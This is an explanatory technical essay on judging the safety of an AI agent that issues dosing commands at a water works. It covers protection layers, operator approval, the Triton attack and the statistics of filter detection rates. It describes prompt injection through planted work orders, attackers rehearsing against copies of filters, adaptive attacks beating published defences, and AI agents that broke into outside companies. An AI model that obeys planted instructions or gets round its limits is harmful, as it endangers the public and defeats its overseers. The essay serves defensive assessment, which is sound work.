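The four safety integrity levels (SILs) apply to a safety function, such as "measure the water's alkalinity at the outlet, and stop the dosing pump if it is too high". They don't apply to a whole plant or an agent. The ranges below come from a reference poster by PR electronics, a maker of signal equipment, with the hours also converted into years.

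| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | The same rate in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | One in 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | One in 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | One in 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | One in 11,400 to 114,000 years |

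A safety function operates in low-demand mode if it is needed no more than once a year, according to the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, which describes SIL 1 as at most one dangerous failure in ten demands. The measure is a probability per demand because a fault does no harm until the function is needed, and technicians may find it first in a routine test. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level* explains that the required probability is the tolerable frequency of the accident divided by the frequency of demands. If strongly alkaline water would reach the outlet once in ten years without the function, and the target is once in 1,000 years, the function may fail in at most 1 demand in 100.

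In high-demand or continuous mode, the next demand is likely to arrive before anyone finds a fault in the safety function. A failure of the function then leads almost directly to an accident, so engineers measure failures per hour.

A gate in front of an agent is in low-demand mode if the agent makes an unsafe proposal only every few years. An attack can change that. If an attacker takes over the agent and sends a thousand unsafe commands in an afternoon, a gate that is broken that day will let at least one through. An assessor should therefore ask for the gate's hourly failure rate as well as its failure probability per demand.

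The figures also leave out systematic failures, which are built into a design. IEC notes that many of their causes can only be assessed qualitatively. Engineers can estimate how often a worn valve will fail at random, but an agent's mistakes are mostly systematic, because the same misleading work order is likely to produce a similar bad command every time. An agent's test results therefore can't establish a SIL, and the levels are more useful for grading the equipment behind it.

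### Multiplying through the layers

Layer-of-protection analysis is the usual way to check whether the barriers meet the target. It appears as an informative annex in BSI's *BS IEC 61511-3* (2003), the British edition of the standard's third part. The analyst takes one accident scenario and multiplies:

frequency of harm = frequency of the initiating event × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

where each *p* is the probability that one protection layer fails when needed. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently.

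At the water works, suppose the agent issues 50 dosing commands a day, or about 18,000 a year, and two of them are unsafe. The operator lists three layers. A learned filter on the control server caught 99% of unsafe commands in tests, so the operator gives it a failure probability of 0.01. A person approves each dosing command on a control-room screen, with a failure probability of 0.1. Finally, a safety instrumented system at SIL 2 stops the dosing pump if water at the outlet is too alkaline, and it fails in 1 demand in 200, or 0.005. The result is

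2 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00001 per year,

which is once in 100,000 years, exactly on target. But an assessor who applies IEC 61511 should reject this calculation.

IEC limits how much risk reduction an operator can claim for the ordinary control system, meaning the controllers, servers and screens that run the process day to day. The limit is a factor of ten unless the operator builds that system to the safety standard, so the filter's 99% in tests counts as 90%. The 2016 edition keeps this limit and also restricts how many times an operator can claim it. Kenexis, a process safety consultancy, describes a maximum of two control-system layers in any scenario, or one if the control system itself starts the accident.

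An agent on the control server is part of the control system, and in this scenario its command starts the accident. The operator may therefore claim one factor of ten for everything else in that system. The filter runs there, and so does the approval screen, along with the readings on it. The corrected calculation is

2 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.001 per year,

or once in 1,000 years, which is a hundred times too often. To close the gap by itself, the safety instrumented system would need a failure probability of 0.00005, which is SIL 4. IEC tells operators to avoid SIL 4 where reasonably practicable, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain, and to consider changing the process or adding layers. Kenexis' *When All You Eggs Are BPCS and SIS Protection Layers* points out that the 2016 edition singles out scenarios that need a risk reduction of 10,000 or more, whether the operator plans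 to get it from one safety system or from several combined with control-system interlocks.

The utility has better options. It could fit a dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful dose even at the lowest flow, which would remove the hazard whatever the agent does. It could let the agent change the dose five times a day instead of fifty, which would cut the frequency tenfold if the share of unsafe commands stays the same. It could also put a gate on separate hardware, outside the control system, and build it to the safety standard. Such a gate with a failure probability of 0.01 would bring the result back to once in 100,000 years.

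This is a strong practical reason to ask where a gate runs before asking how good it is. A gate on the agent's server has to share a single factor of ten in credit with the filter and the approval screen, even if it has a flawless proof. This ceiling is sensible because a proof of the gate's logic doesn't cover a server crash or an intruder who replaces the software. A learned filter on separate hardware could in principle earn more credit too, but its developer would struggle to meet the safety standard.

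IEC also does not let analysts assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous demands less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. If an operator proposes a much lower frequency because the agent has run for a year without an unsafe command, the assessor should not go below this limit, which applies even to conventional equipment with decades of service behind it. At the limit, with one factor of ten and the original safety system, the water works would have an accident about once in 23,000 years, more than four times as often as the target allows, so no test record for the agent could make up for weak barriers behind it.

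### Human approval as a layer

Analysts commonly assign a failure probability of 0.1 to a trained operator's response to an alarm. This convention is based on a situation in which the operator knows what the alarm means, has a written procedure for the next step, and has enough time to act. Many guides call for at least ten minutes between the alarm and the last moment at which action would help.

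Approving an agent's commands is a different task because the operator has to spot one bad proposal in a long series of good ones, without any warning. At the water works, the agent proposes about 9,000 sound dosing commands for every unsafe one. If five operators share the shifts, each sees an unsafe dosing command about once every two and a half years. They also have to review the agent's other proposals. With 200 approvals in a twelve-hour shift, an operator with no other work has less than four minutes for each.

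Human approvers tend to trust the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it were more likely to miss the event than students without an aid. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice even when their gauges contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. These studies mostly used aviation and other monitoring tasks, so the exact rates may not transfer to a control room, but they give no reason to think approvers would be immune.

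High workload makes operators less reliable. In the eleven minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, the two operators faced 275 alarms, according to HSE's investigation. An agent is likely to be busiest during this kind of upset. The nine agencies led by CISA warn that false alarms from AI add to operators' mental load and distract them, which can cause further errors. They also warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

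The operator's approval also has to rest on information that the agent did not supply. If the screen shows only the agent's proposal, its explanation and readings from the sensors it used, the operator can only check whether they are consistent with one another. An attacker who planted an instruction in a work order may also have planted a convincing reason for it. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors, including their own senses. IEC applies a similar principle when the response to a fault inside a safety instrumented system depends on an operator acting on an alarm. The alarm then counts as part of the safety system and must be independent of ordinary control.

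An assessor could reasonably accept a failure probability of 0.1 for operator approval if the operator has a separate source of information, several minutes per decision and the power to refuse without penalty. If the operator approves hundreds of commands a day on the agent's own summary, a probability close to 1 is more realistic. The utility can also measure the failure probability by slipping known unsafe proposals into the approval queue and blocking them from reaching the equipment. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into scans. The share of the unsafe proposals that operators approve is direct evidence of how well the layer works, at least against the kinds of mistake in the test.

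### When one cause defeats several layers

All of these calculations assume that the layers fail independently. Suppose the water works now has the separate gate. Its layers are the control system's single factor of ten (0.1), the gate (0.01) and the safety instrumented system (0.005), and together they let through 5 unsafe commands in a million. Now suppose that all three are on the same network, and that in one case out of a hundred, an intruder who caused the unsafe command has also disabled all three layers. The combined probability of failure becomes

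0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000005 ≈ 0.01.

With two unsafe commands a year, harm now occurs once in 50 years, 2,000 times more often than the target allows. Making each layer ten times more reliable would still leave about a 0.01 probability that all of them fail on an unsafe command, because almost all the risk comes from the shared network. To meet the target, the shared cause could be present in no more than 5 unsafe commands in a million, even if the layers never failed for any other reason. No utility has enough data to show that by measurement, so the argument has to be based on the design.

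IEC requires operators to check that common-cause failures are rare enough to meet the overall target. The check covers the layers' independence, physical separation and diversity, meaning how far they use different technology. One IEC example is a dirty process fluid that plugs both a relief valve and the safety system's sensors. For an agent, the equivalents include a shared network, login server or sensor, and a vendor who can update everything remotely. An agent and its gate can also share a model of the process. Adding a second copy of the same equipment does not solve the problem. Kenexis, a consultancy, says that having a standby control unit ready to take over is not redundancy. Two filters built on the same language model could likewise fail for the same reason.

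This happened in 2017, when intruders used malware known as Triton to attack the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The intruders moved through the office and control networks to the safety system. Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems* reports that they already had access to the control system, and could have shut the plant down from there, when they went on to the safety controllers.

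The intruders reached the controllers through the workstation that engineers used to program them, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The malware changed the software in the controllers' memory, which gave the intruders full remote control. US prosecutors allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* that the aim was to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared normal. Nobody has tested this allegation at trial.

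The plant escaped because the malware had bugs that caused faults in several safety controllers. The controllers shut the process down automatically, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intruders. The plant had two emergency shutdowns. The attack stopped the refinery for several days, according to CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022).

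An ordinary layer-of-protection analysis would have multiplied the failure probabilities of the control system and the safety system. The same intruders reached both systems, and neither probability accounted for an intrusion. The controllers failed safely, but only because of errors that a more careful attacker could have corrected. The FBI reports that after the second shutdown, the intruders got back into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

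Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) reported in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the same group had also been found in a second facility. The group spent almost a year in that facility's networks before it reached the safety system's workstation, according to Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON*.

The FBI advises plants to keep safety systems on isolated networks, let data out only through one-way gateways, and control the physical key that puts a safety controller into programming mode. The same precautions apply to an agent, which can receive any safety system readings it needs through a one-way gateway. If any route leads from the agent's server to the safety workstation, the assessor should give the safety system no credit against an attacker who has taken over the agent.

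### Grading attackers instead of counting failures

A failure probability of 0.005 describes a controller that fails at random in about 1 demand in 200. An attacker who knows a flaw in that controller can make it fail every time, at whatever moment does the most damage, even if it has never failed before. The frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones, because someone can publish a new method and suddenly change the odds. Nor can a utility conclude that attacks are rare because it has never noticed one. The second Triton victim had intruders in its networks for a year without noticing them.

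For deliberate attacks, the assessor can use the security levels of IEC 62443, which grade the attacker instead. The table gives each level's definition from *Security Lifecycles* by ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the standard. It also gives the typical attacker for each level, taken from Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*.

| Security level | What the system should withstand (ISAGCA) | Typical source (Schneider Electric) |
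|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Casual or accidental misuse | A person making a mistake |
| SL2 | Simple means, low resources, generic skills, low motivation | A criminal or lone hacker |
| SL3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills in control systems, moderate motivation | A hacktivist or terrorist group |
| SL4 | Sophisticated means, extended resources, skills in control systems, high motivation | A nation state |

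On this scale, the Triton intruders belong at SL4. Many products are designed for much lower levels. *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends that makers of control-system components aim for at least SL2, on the grounds that adequate security requires SL2 capabilities. A component that meets this recommendation may still offer little protection against a team like Triton's.

ISAGCA also distinguishes the level a plant aims for, the level its equipment can reach and the level the plant has achieved. Vendors' certificates usually concern what the equipment can reach. An assessor needs the achieved level, which also depends on how the utility has configured the equipment and who holds the passwords.

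Security levels are grades, so no one can multiply them or convert them into a failure probability. Two barriers at SL2 do not add up to SL4, because an attacker who can defeat one can probably defeat the other.

The scale fits AI agents badly in two ways. First, planting a sentence in a work order takes little money and no knowledge of control systems, so an attacker at SL2 might get an agent to do something that would otherwise take the skills of SL3 or SL4. The operator should therefore grade the attacker by what it takes to influence the agent rather than to attack the equipment directly. Second, the levels above SL1 assume an intentional violation. The laboratories' agents that broke into outside companies in 2026 were skilled but, by all indications, had no wish to attack anyone. The scale has no better category for an agent that may look for ways around its limits, so an assessor could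 treat it as an intruder at SL3 who is already inside the network.

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 added a requirement for a security risk assessment, which Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) calls the most notable change from a process safety perspective. An operator therefore has good reason to make two claims about an agent. The first gives a frequency for mistakes and breakdowns, such as once in 100,000 years. The second might read: "An attacker at SL3 who can alter every document the agent reads, and who keeps trying, cannot use the agent to send water above pH 11 out of the works." This claim has no frequency, and a single successful attack would refute it, so the filter's 99% figure cannot support it alone.

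## Judging a measured detection rate

Suppose a vendor tells the water works that its filter "detects 99% of unsafe commands". Suppose also that nobody is adapting to the filter, so the unsafe commands are the agent's own mistakes. Even in this easier case, the assessor can't use the figure without knowing how many safe commands the filter blocks, how many unsafe commands the vendor tested it on, and where those commands came from.

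### Detection, false alarms and precision

A test of a filter produces three rates that people often confuse:

- detection rate = unsafe commands flagged ÷ all unsafe commands
- false-alarm rate = safe commands flagged ÷ all safe commands
- precision = unsafe commands flagged ÷ all commands flagged

If the filter blocks every command it flags, its unsafe-approval rate is the share of unsafe commands it misses, and its false-rejection rate is its false-alarm rate. An operator experiences the filter's precision, which is the chance that a given alarm is real. Precision depends on both the filter and the base rate, which is how common unsafe commands are.

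Suppose one command in 100,000 is unsafe, and the filter has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Ten million commands would give roughly these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe commands | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe commands | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms are real, which is about one in a hundred. In general, for a base rate *u*, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*,

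precision = *du* / (*du* + *f*(1 − *u*)).

The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of assuming that an alarm from a 99% accurate filter is 99% likely to be real. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that detects intruders in computer networks. In the example, perfect detection would raise precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%, while cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, the same as the base rate.

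Low precision is sometimes harmless, although CISA and its partner agencies ask operators to compare false alarms with real events. The same filter would raise about 18 false alarms and two real ones a year on the water works' 18,000 dosing commands, two of which are unsafe. An operator can easily investigate 20 alarms a year. A monitor with the same false-alarm rate that checks the plant's readings every second would raise 86 false alarms a day, and operators would soon learn to dismiss them. The assessor should therefore ask for the number of false alarms per shift as well as the false-alarm rate.

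The average also doesn't show when the false alarms happen. A filter trained on normal operation is likely to flag emergency commands as unusual, so its false alarms may cluster in the hours when blocking a command does the most harm. A filter with a false-rejection rate of 0.1% over a year could still block half the load-shedding commands in a storm, if there were few enough of them.

Both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate depend on the threshold, the score above which the filter flags a command. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe commands but also blocks more safe ones. Any filter can reach 99% detection if it flags nearly everything. The vendor should report both rates at the threshold the plant will use.

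### What a clean record shows

A detection rate also needs a sample size. If the filter caught 99 of 100 unsafe commands, its true miss rate could still be as high as 4.7%, at 95% confidence. If it caught 990 of 1,000, that upper limit falls to 1.7%.

The most impressive result, no misses at all, is the easiest to analyse. Suppose the filter misses each unsafe command with probability *p*, and a tester tries *n* unsafe commands, each independent of the others. The chance of a clean record is

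(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The tester wants to know how large *p* could be before a clean record would be surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a detector misses nothing in n trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its miss rate at about 3/n. After 500 trials without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. In Rafy's simulation, the gate stopped all 421 unsafe commands. Taken only as a measurement, that result would bound its unsafe-approval rate at about 0.7%.

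*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the failure-free record needed to support a range of claims. The table shows some of these, with hours also converted to years.

| Claim | Clean record for 95% confidence | Clean record for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 100 demands | 300 demands | 460 demands |
| At most 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
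| At most 10⁻⁵ failures per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours (52 years) |
| At most 10⁻⁷ failures per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,200 years) |

The target in the top row is easy to test. The separate gate at the water works needed a failure probability of 0.01, and a tester could try 300 unsafe commands in an afternoon. But demonstrating the target for the whole works, one accident in 100,000 years, would take 300,000 years without an accident. A practical alternative is to test each layer against a modest target and argue separately that the layers are independent.

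Only unsafe commands test a filter's detection rate. In a year when the filter checked 18,000 dosing commands and nothing went wrong, only two of the commands were unsafe, so the filter had two chances to miss one. A filter that catches 22% of unsafe commands would catch both of them 5% of the time. Normal operation provides good evidence about false alarms but almost none about detection. To measure detection, a tester has to submit known unsafe commands with the equipment disconnected.

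A single miss raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. The vendor may prefer to fix the fault and continue the count, but the fix could have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be another long run without failures. The argument is strong for a learned filter, because retraining it on the command it missed can change its response to thousands of others.

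### When the trials don't count

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. Ladkin and Littlewood write that the test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in service, and that a similar distribution is not enough. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The test record doesn't include that combination because nobody considers maintenance part of normal operation. A new customer's plant occasionally produces it, and each time the software stops doing its job, even though the plant's inputs differ from the test inputs in no other way.

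They also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Trials with the satellites available would not have revealed this dependence, however many were run.

Ladkin and Littlewood's other conditions include perfect detection of failures, a constant chance of failure, and software that carries no memory from one trial to the next. If each command counts as a trial, a filter that starts afresh with each command can meet the memory condition, but an agent that remembers its previous conversations cannot. For software that resets at known points, Ladkin and Littlewood allow everything between two resets to be treated as one trial. If the agent restarts with each twelve-hour shift, one shift is one trial, and 30,000 trials take 41 years.

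Test sets for language models often break the independence condition. Suppose a tester writes 30 unsafe commands and has a program reword each one a thousand times, which gives 30,000 cases. If the filter responds the same way to every version of a command, the tester has only 30 independent trials, and a test with no misses bounds the miss rate at about 10% instead of 0.01%. The effective number of trials is usually somewhere between 30 and 30,000. To estimate it, survey statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each command and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 1,000 and a ρ of only 0.1, the 30,000 cases count as about 300 independent trials, and the bound is about 1%.

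### Why very low rates are out of reach

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing cannot establish failure rates as low as the most critical systems require. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. On average, a tester would wait 10¹⁰ hours, more than a million years, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

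Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by showing that if an observer starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for *t* hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next *t* hours. After a thousand hours without failure, for example, the system has an even chance of running for another thousand. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because the common faults show up first and fixing the rarer ones that remain improves reliability less. In one military-style command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure less than quadrupled.

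A tester who combines several mediocre safeguards to get around these limits must also show that they fail independently, which Butler and Finelli argue takes as much testing as the original claim. If two filters each miss one unsafe command in 1,000, a tester can check each with 3,000 trials, and together they would miss one in a million if they failed independently. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If two of these failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a tester could run them for a century and probably see no joint failure. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts.

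Butler and Finelli allow an exception that matters for agents. A system that receives few inputs in service, but can process them quickly in a test, can accumulate centuries of use in a short time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their ten-hour requirement would take over a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but 16 months for one that handles a single input a day. They set this case aside because such systems rarely operate in real time, but a filter that checks 50 dosing commands a day is fairly close to this case.

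Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheaper computers have made very long tests feasible, but point out that doubt remains about the test equipment and the oracle, the program or person that decides whether each result was correct. For a command filter, the oracle has to know which commands are truly unsafe. If both the oracle and the filter overlook the delayed effect of fixing the dosing pump before cutting the flow, every simulated trial of that sequence will be wrongly counted as a success, however many are run.

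They also complain that other writers credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, though they never set one. The limit depends on the system, the confidence required and how much testing somebody will pay for, so an assessor shouldn't reject a claim of 10⁻⁵ simply because the number is so small.

### Using what the assessor already knows

The rule of three uses only the test results. An assessor may also know that the same filter has worked well elsewhere, or that engineers have analysed part of its code. Bayesian methods combine such knowledge with the test results. They start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes the assessor's beliefs before the test. One objection is that an optimistic prior can produce almost any answer.

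Conservative Bayesian inference is a reply to that objection. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the most pessimistic result among all the priors that fit them. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review a simple version. The assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is no worse than a strict engineering goal ε, and wants to know how far a clean test supports a looser bound *b*. In the worst case, a good filter only just meets the goal ε, and a bad one is only just worse than *b*, where a test is least likely to expose it. After *n* clean trials, the assessor's confidence in the bound is then at least

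θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

Take a required bound of 1 in 10,000 and a goal of 1 in 100,000. The number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on what the assessor believed beforehand:

| Prior confidence that the filter meets the goal | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

Compared with the rule of three, good prior evidence cuts the testing needed by about three quarters, while a sceptical assessor needs nearly twice as much. For testing to raise worst-case confidence, the assessor's prior belief must also be about a stricter goal than the bound. If the assessor is 90% confident that the filter meets a bound of 1 in 10,000 and has no view on any stricter goal, the worst-case confidence stays at 90% however long the test runs, because a filter just inside the bound and one just outside it behave almost identically.

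The method is less reassuring when the trials may not be independent. Salako and Zhao find that if prior confidence is too low, favourable results eventually reduce confidence in the system. In some scenarios, a perfect record supports a weaker claim than a record with a few failures, because an unbroken run of successes can be a sign that the tests were too similar to reveal much. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the worst-case results to more detailed beliefs and to tests with failures. They caution that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, statistical model and set of observations, so an assessor can't reuse an earlier prior for a new question.

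The weak point is the 90% prior confidence. Starting from no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next product will succeed after a run of *n* successes. If the vendor's last ten filters all met the strict goal, that probability is 11/12, or 92%. But confirming that each earlier filter met a goal of 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 clean trials per filter. The new filter would also have to be similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between two learned models. I expect few vendors of learned safeguards could support a prior confidence near 90%, though the developer of a short, conventionally written gate might.

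### Scores from test beds

Most published results for learned detectors on control-system data come from test beds, which are small working plants built for research. The best known is SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its original data set records 51 sensors and actuators every second over seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers carried out 36 attacks. The usual detector learns what normal readings look like and raises an alarm when readings deviate from them. Because it monitors the process rather than an agent's commands, its score is little evidence of how well a command filter would work.

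A detection rate measured at one plant is a poor predictor of the rate at another. Deng and Hooi's *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) gives a typical example, using a detector that learns how the sensors relate to one another. On SWaT, the detector had a precision of 99% and flagged 68% of the attack time. On WADI, a water distribution test bed at the same university, its precision was similar, but it flagged only 40% of the attack time, even though Deng and Hooi trained it separately on WADI's data.

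The number of attacks in the SWaT data is also small, at 36. Together they last more than 50,000 seconds, but the seconds within one attack are far from independent. A detector that caught all 36 could still miss about 8% of attacks of the same kind. Attacks also take up about 12% of those four days, while a real plant may go years without one. A detector that flags 80% of attack seconds and 1% of normal seconds has a precision of 92% on SWaT, but below 0.01% in a plant where one second in a million belongs to an attack.

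Scoring rules can inflate results further. Under a common rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags any second of an attack is credited with detecting every second of it. The rationale is sensible, since an operator needs only one alarm per attack. But a program that ignores the sensors and raises an alarm at random in 1% of all seconds has a 99.8% chance of hitting a ten-minute attack at least once. If all the attacks in SWaT lasted that long, the program would appear to detect nearly all of them, with a precision of about 93%. Kim and colleagues showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) that random scores can outperform published detectors under this rule. An operator would learn more from the number of attacks caught, the delay before each alarm and the number of false alarms per day.

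Some detectors also train on examples of the attacks they later have to find. Their reported detection rates are often above 99%. In *A False Sense of Security?* (2022), Kus and colleagues left types of attack out of the training data, and the detection rate for some of them fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%. An agent's next serious mistake may well be of a type missing from the training data.

*Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?* (Wolsing et al., 2022) compared complex detectors with simple ones that check, for example, whether a reading has left its normal range or is changing too fast. The simple detectors performed about as well on four industrial data sets. A vendor should be able to show that a learned detector beats such checks on the customer's own plant. Newer detectors may score higher on SWaT, but a higher score can't make up for a test with only 36 attacks or a lenient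 scoring rule.

### Questions for the vendor

An assessor who receives a claim of 99% detection can start with these questions:

- Who chose the test cases? Someone other than the vendor should choose them, fix them before the test and keep them out of the training data. The vendor should also disclose any cases it removed and why.
- Are the cases independent? The assessor needs the number of different hazards, original commands and plant conditions behind the total. If 10,000 cases come from 50 original commands, the cautious calculation uses 50.
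- Do the cases match the plant? They should cover the commands that this plant's equipment accepts, including dangerous sequences, and the plant's start-ups, maintenance and upsets. A score from a test bed or another customer's site is only a reason to run the test here.
- What do false alarms cost at the stated setting? The vendor should give the number per shift at the threshold that produced the 99%, with separate figures for normal operation and emergencies. The operator should then say what happens to the process when the filter wrongly blocks each type of command.

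## Testing a learned safeguard against an adversary who keeps trying

Suppose the water works' filter catches 99% of unsafe commands, and an independent tester has confirmed this on thousands of varied cases. An attacker sends work orders to the utility, each with hidden instructions meant to make the agent raise the caustic soda dose. When the filter stops the first attempt, the attacker sends another. The tester's 99% is the chance of stopping one attempt, but the utility needs to know the chance of stopping all of them, which depends on how many attempts the attacker can make and what the attacker learns from each.

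### How attempts add up

Call the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguard its slip rate, *p*. If the attempts are independent, *k* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

At a slip rate of 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within about 460.

| Slip rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
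|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

To keep an adversary's chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts below 1%, the safeguard must fail on no more than about one attempt in a million. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 3 million independent attacks without a success to demonstrate that with 95% confidence.

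A slip rate of 1% is good by current standards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic measured this rate against an adaptive attacker, and describes it as still a meaningful risk.

An attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average to get past the filter, so raising detection from 95% to 99% increases the expected number from 20 to 100. The same improvement makes accidents from the agent's own mistakes five times rarer for as long as the plant runs, but it only delays an attacker. Someone who can plant one work order a day needs about three months instead of three weeks, and a script that makes 100 attempts an hour needs an hour instead of twelve minutes.

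### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, but real safeguards have weak spots. Suppose the filter always catches a direct command to raise the dose, but always misses the sequence that holds the dosing pump at a fixed rate and then cuts the flow. If the sequence makes up 1% of the test cases, the tester will report 99% detection. An attacker could repeat the direct command indefinitely without success, then succeed the first time they try the sequence.

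Attackers also learn what the filter overlooks as they keep trying. Suppose the slip rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after every ten attempts. The chance of at least one success within 100 attempts is then 42%, compared with 10% if the rate stayed at 0.1%. After one success, the attacker can reuse what worked, so a second usually takes far less effort.

An attacker can do much of this learning outside the utility's systems. An attacker who buys the same commercial filter can try a million commands on it without alerting the utility, then send only the one that gets past the filter.

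Alarms and lockouts help the defender. Suppose each blocked attempt leads staff to shut the attacker out for good with probability *d*. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*].

With a slip rate of 1%, the attacker's overall chance of success is 50% if staff act on one blocked attempt in a hundred, 9% if they act on one in ten, and 2% if they act on half of them. If the first blocked attempt always ends the attack, the chance is 1%. A utility may therefore gain more from investigating every alarm than from buying a better filter. The filter in the earlier example raised about 18 false alarms a year on dosing commands, few enough that the water works could suspend the agent after each alarm until someone found the cause. An attacker could then take the agent out of service at will, which is tolerable if the plant runs safely without it.

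This benefit depends on having someone to respond. John Watters, a security executive quoted by SC Media, says a typical water utility has one IT person who covers everything from email to the controllers. A lockout also doesn't stop an attacker who has already rehearsed the attack on another copy of the filter.

### Twelve published defences

Developers often test safeguards on a fixed collection of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Some of the defences protect against prompt injection and others against users who try to make a model break its rules. The developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

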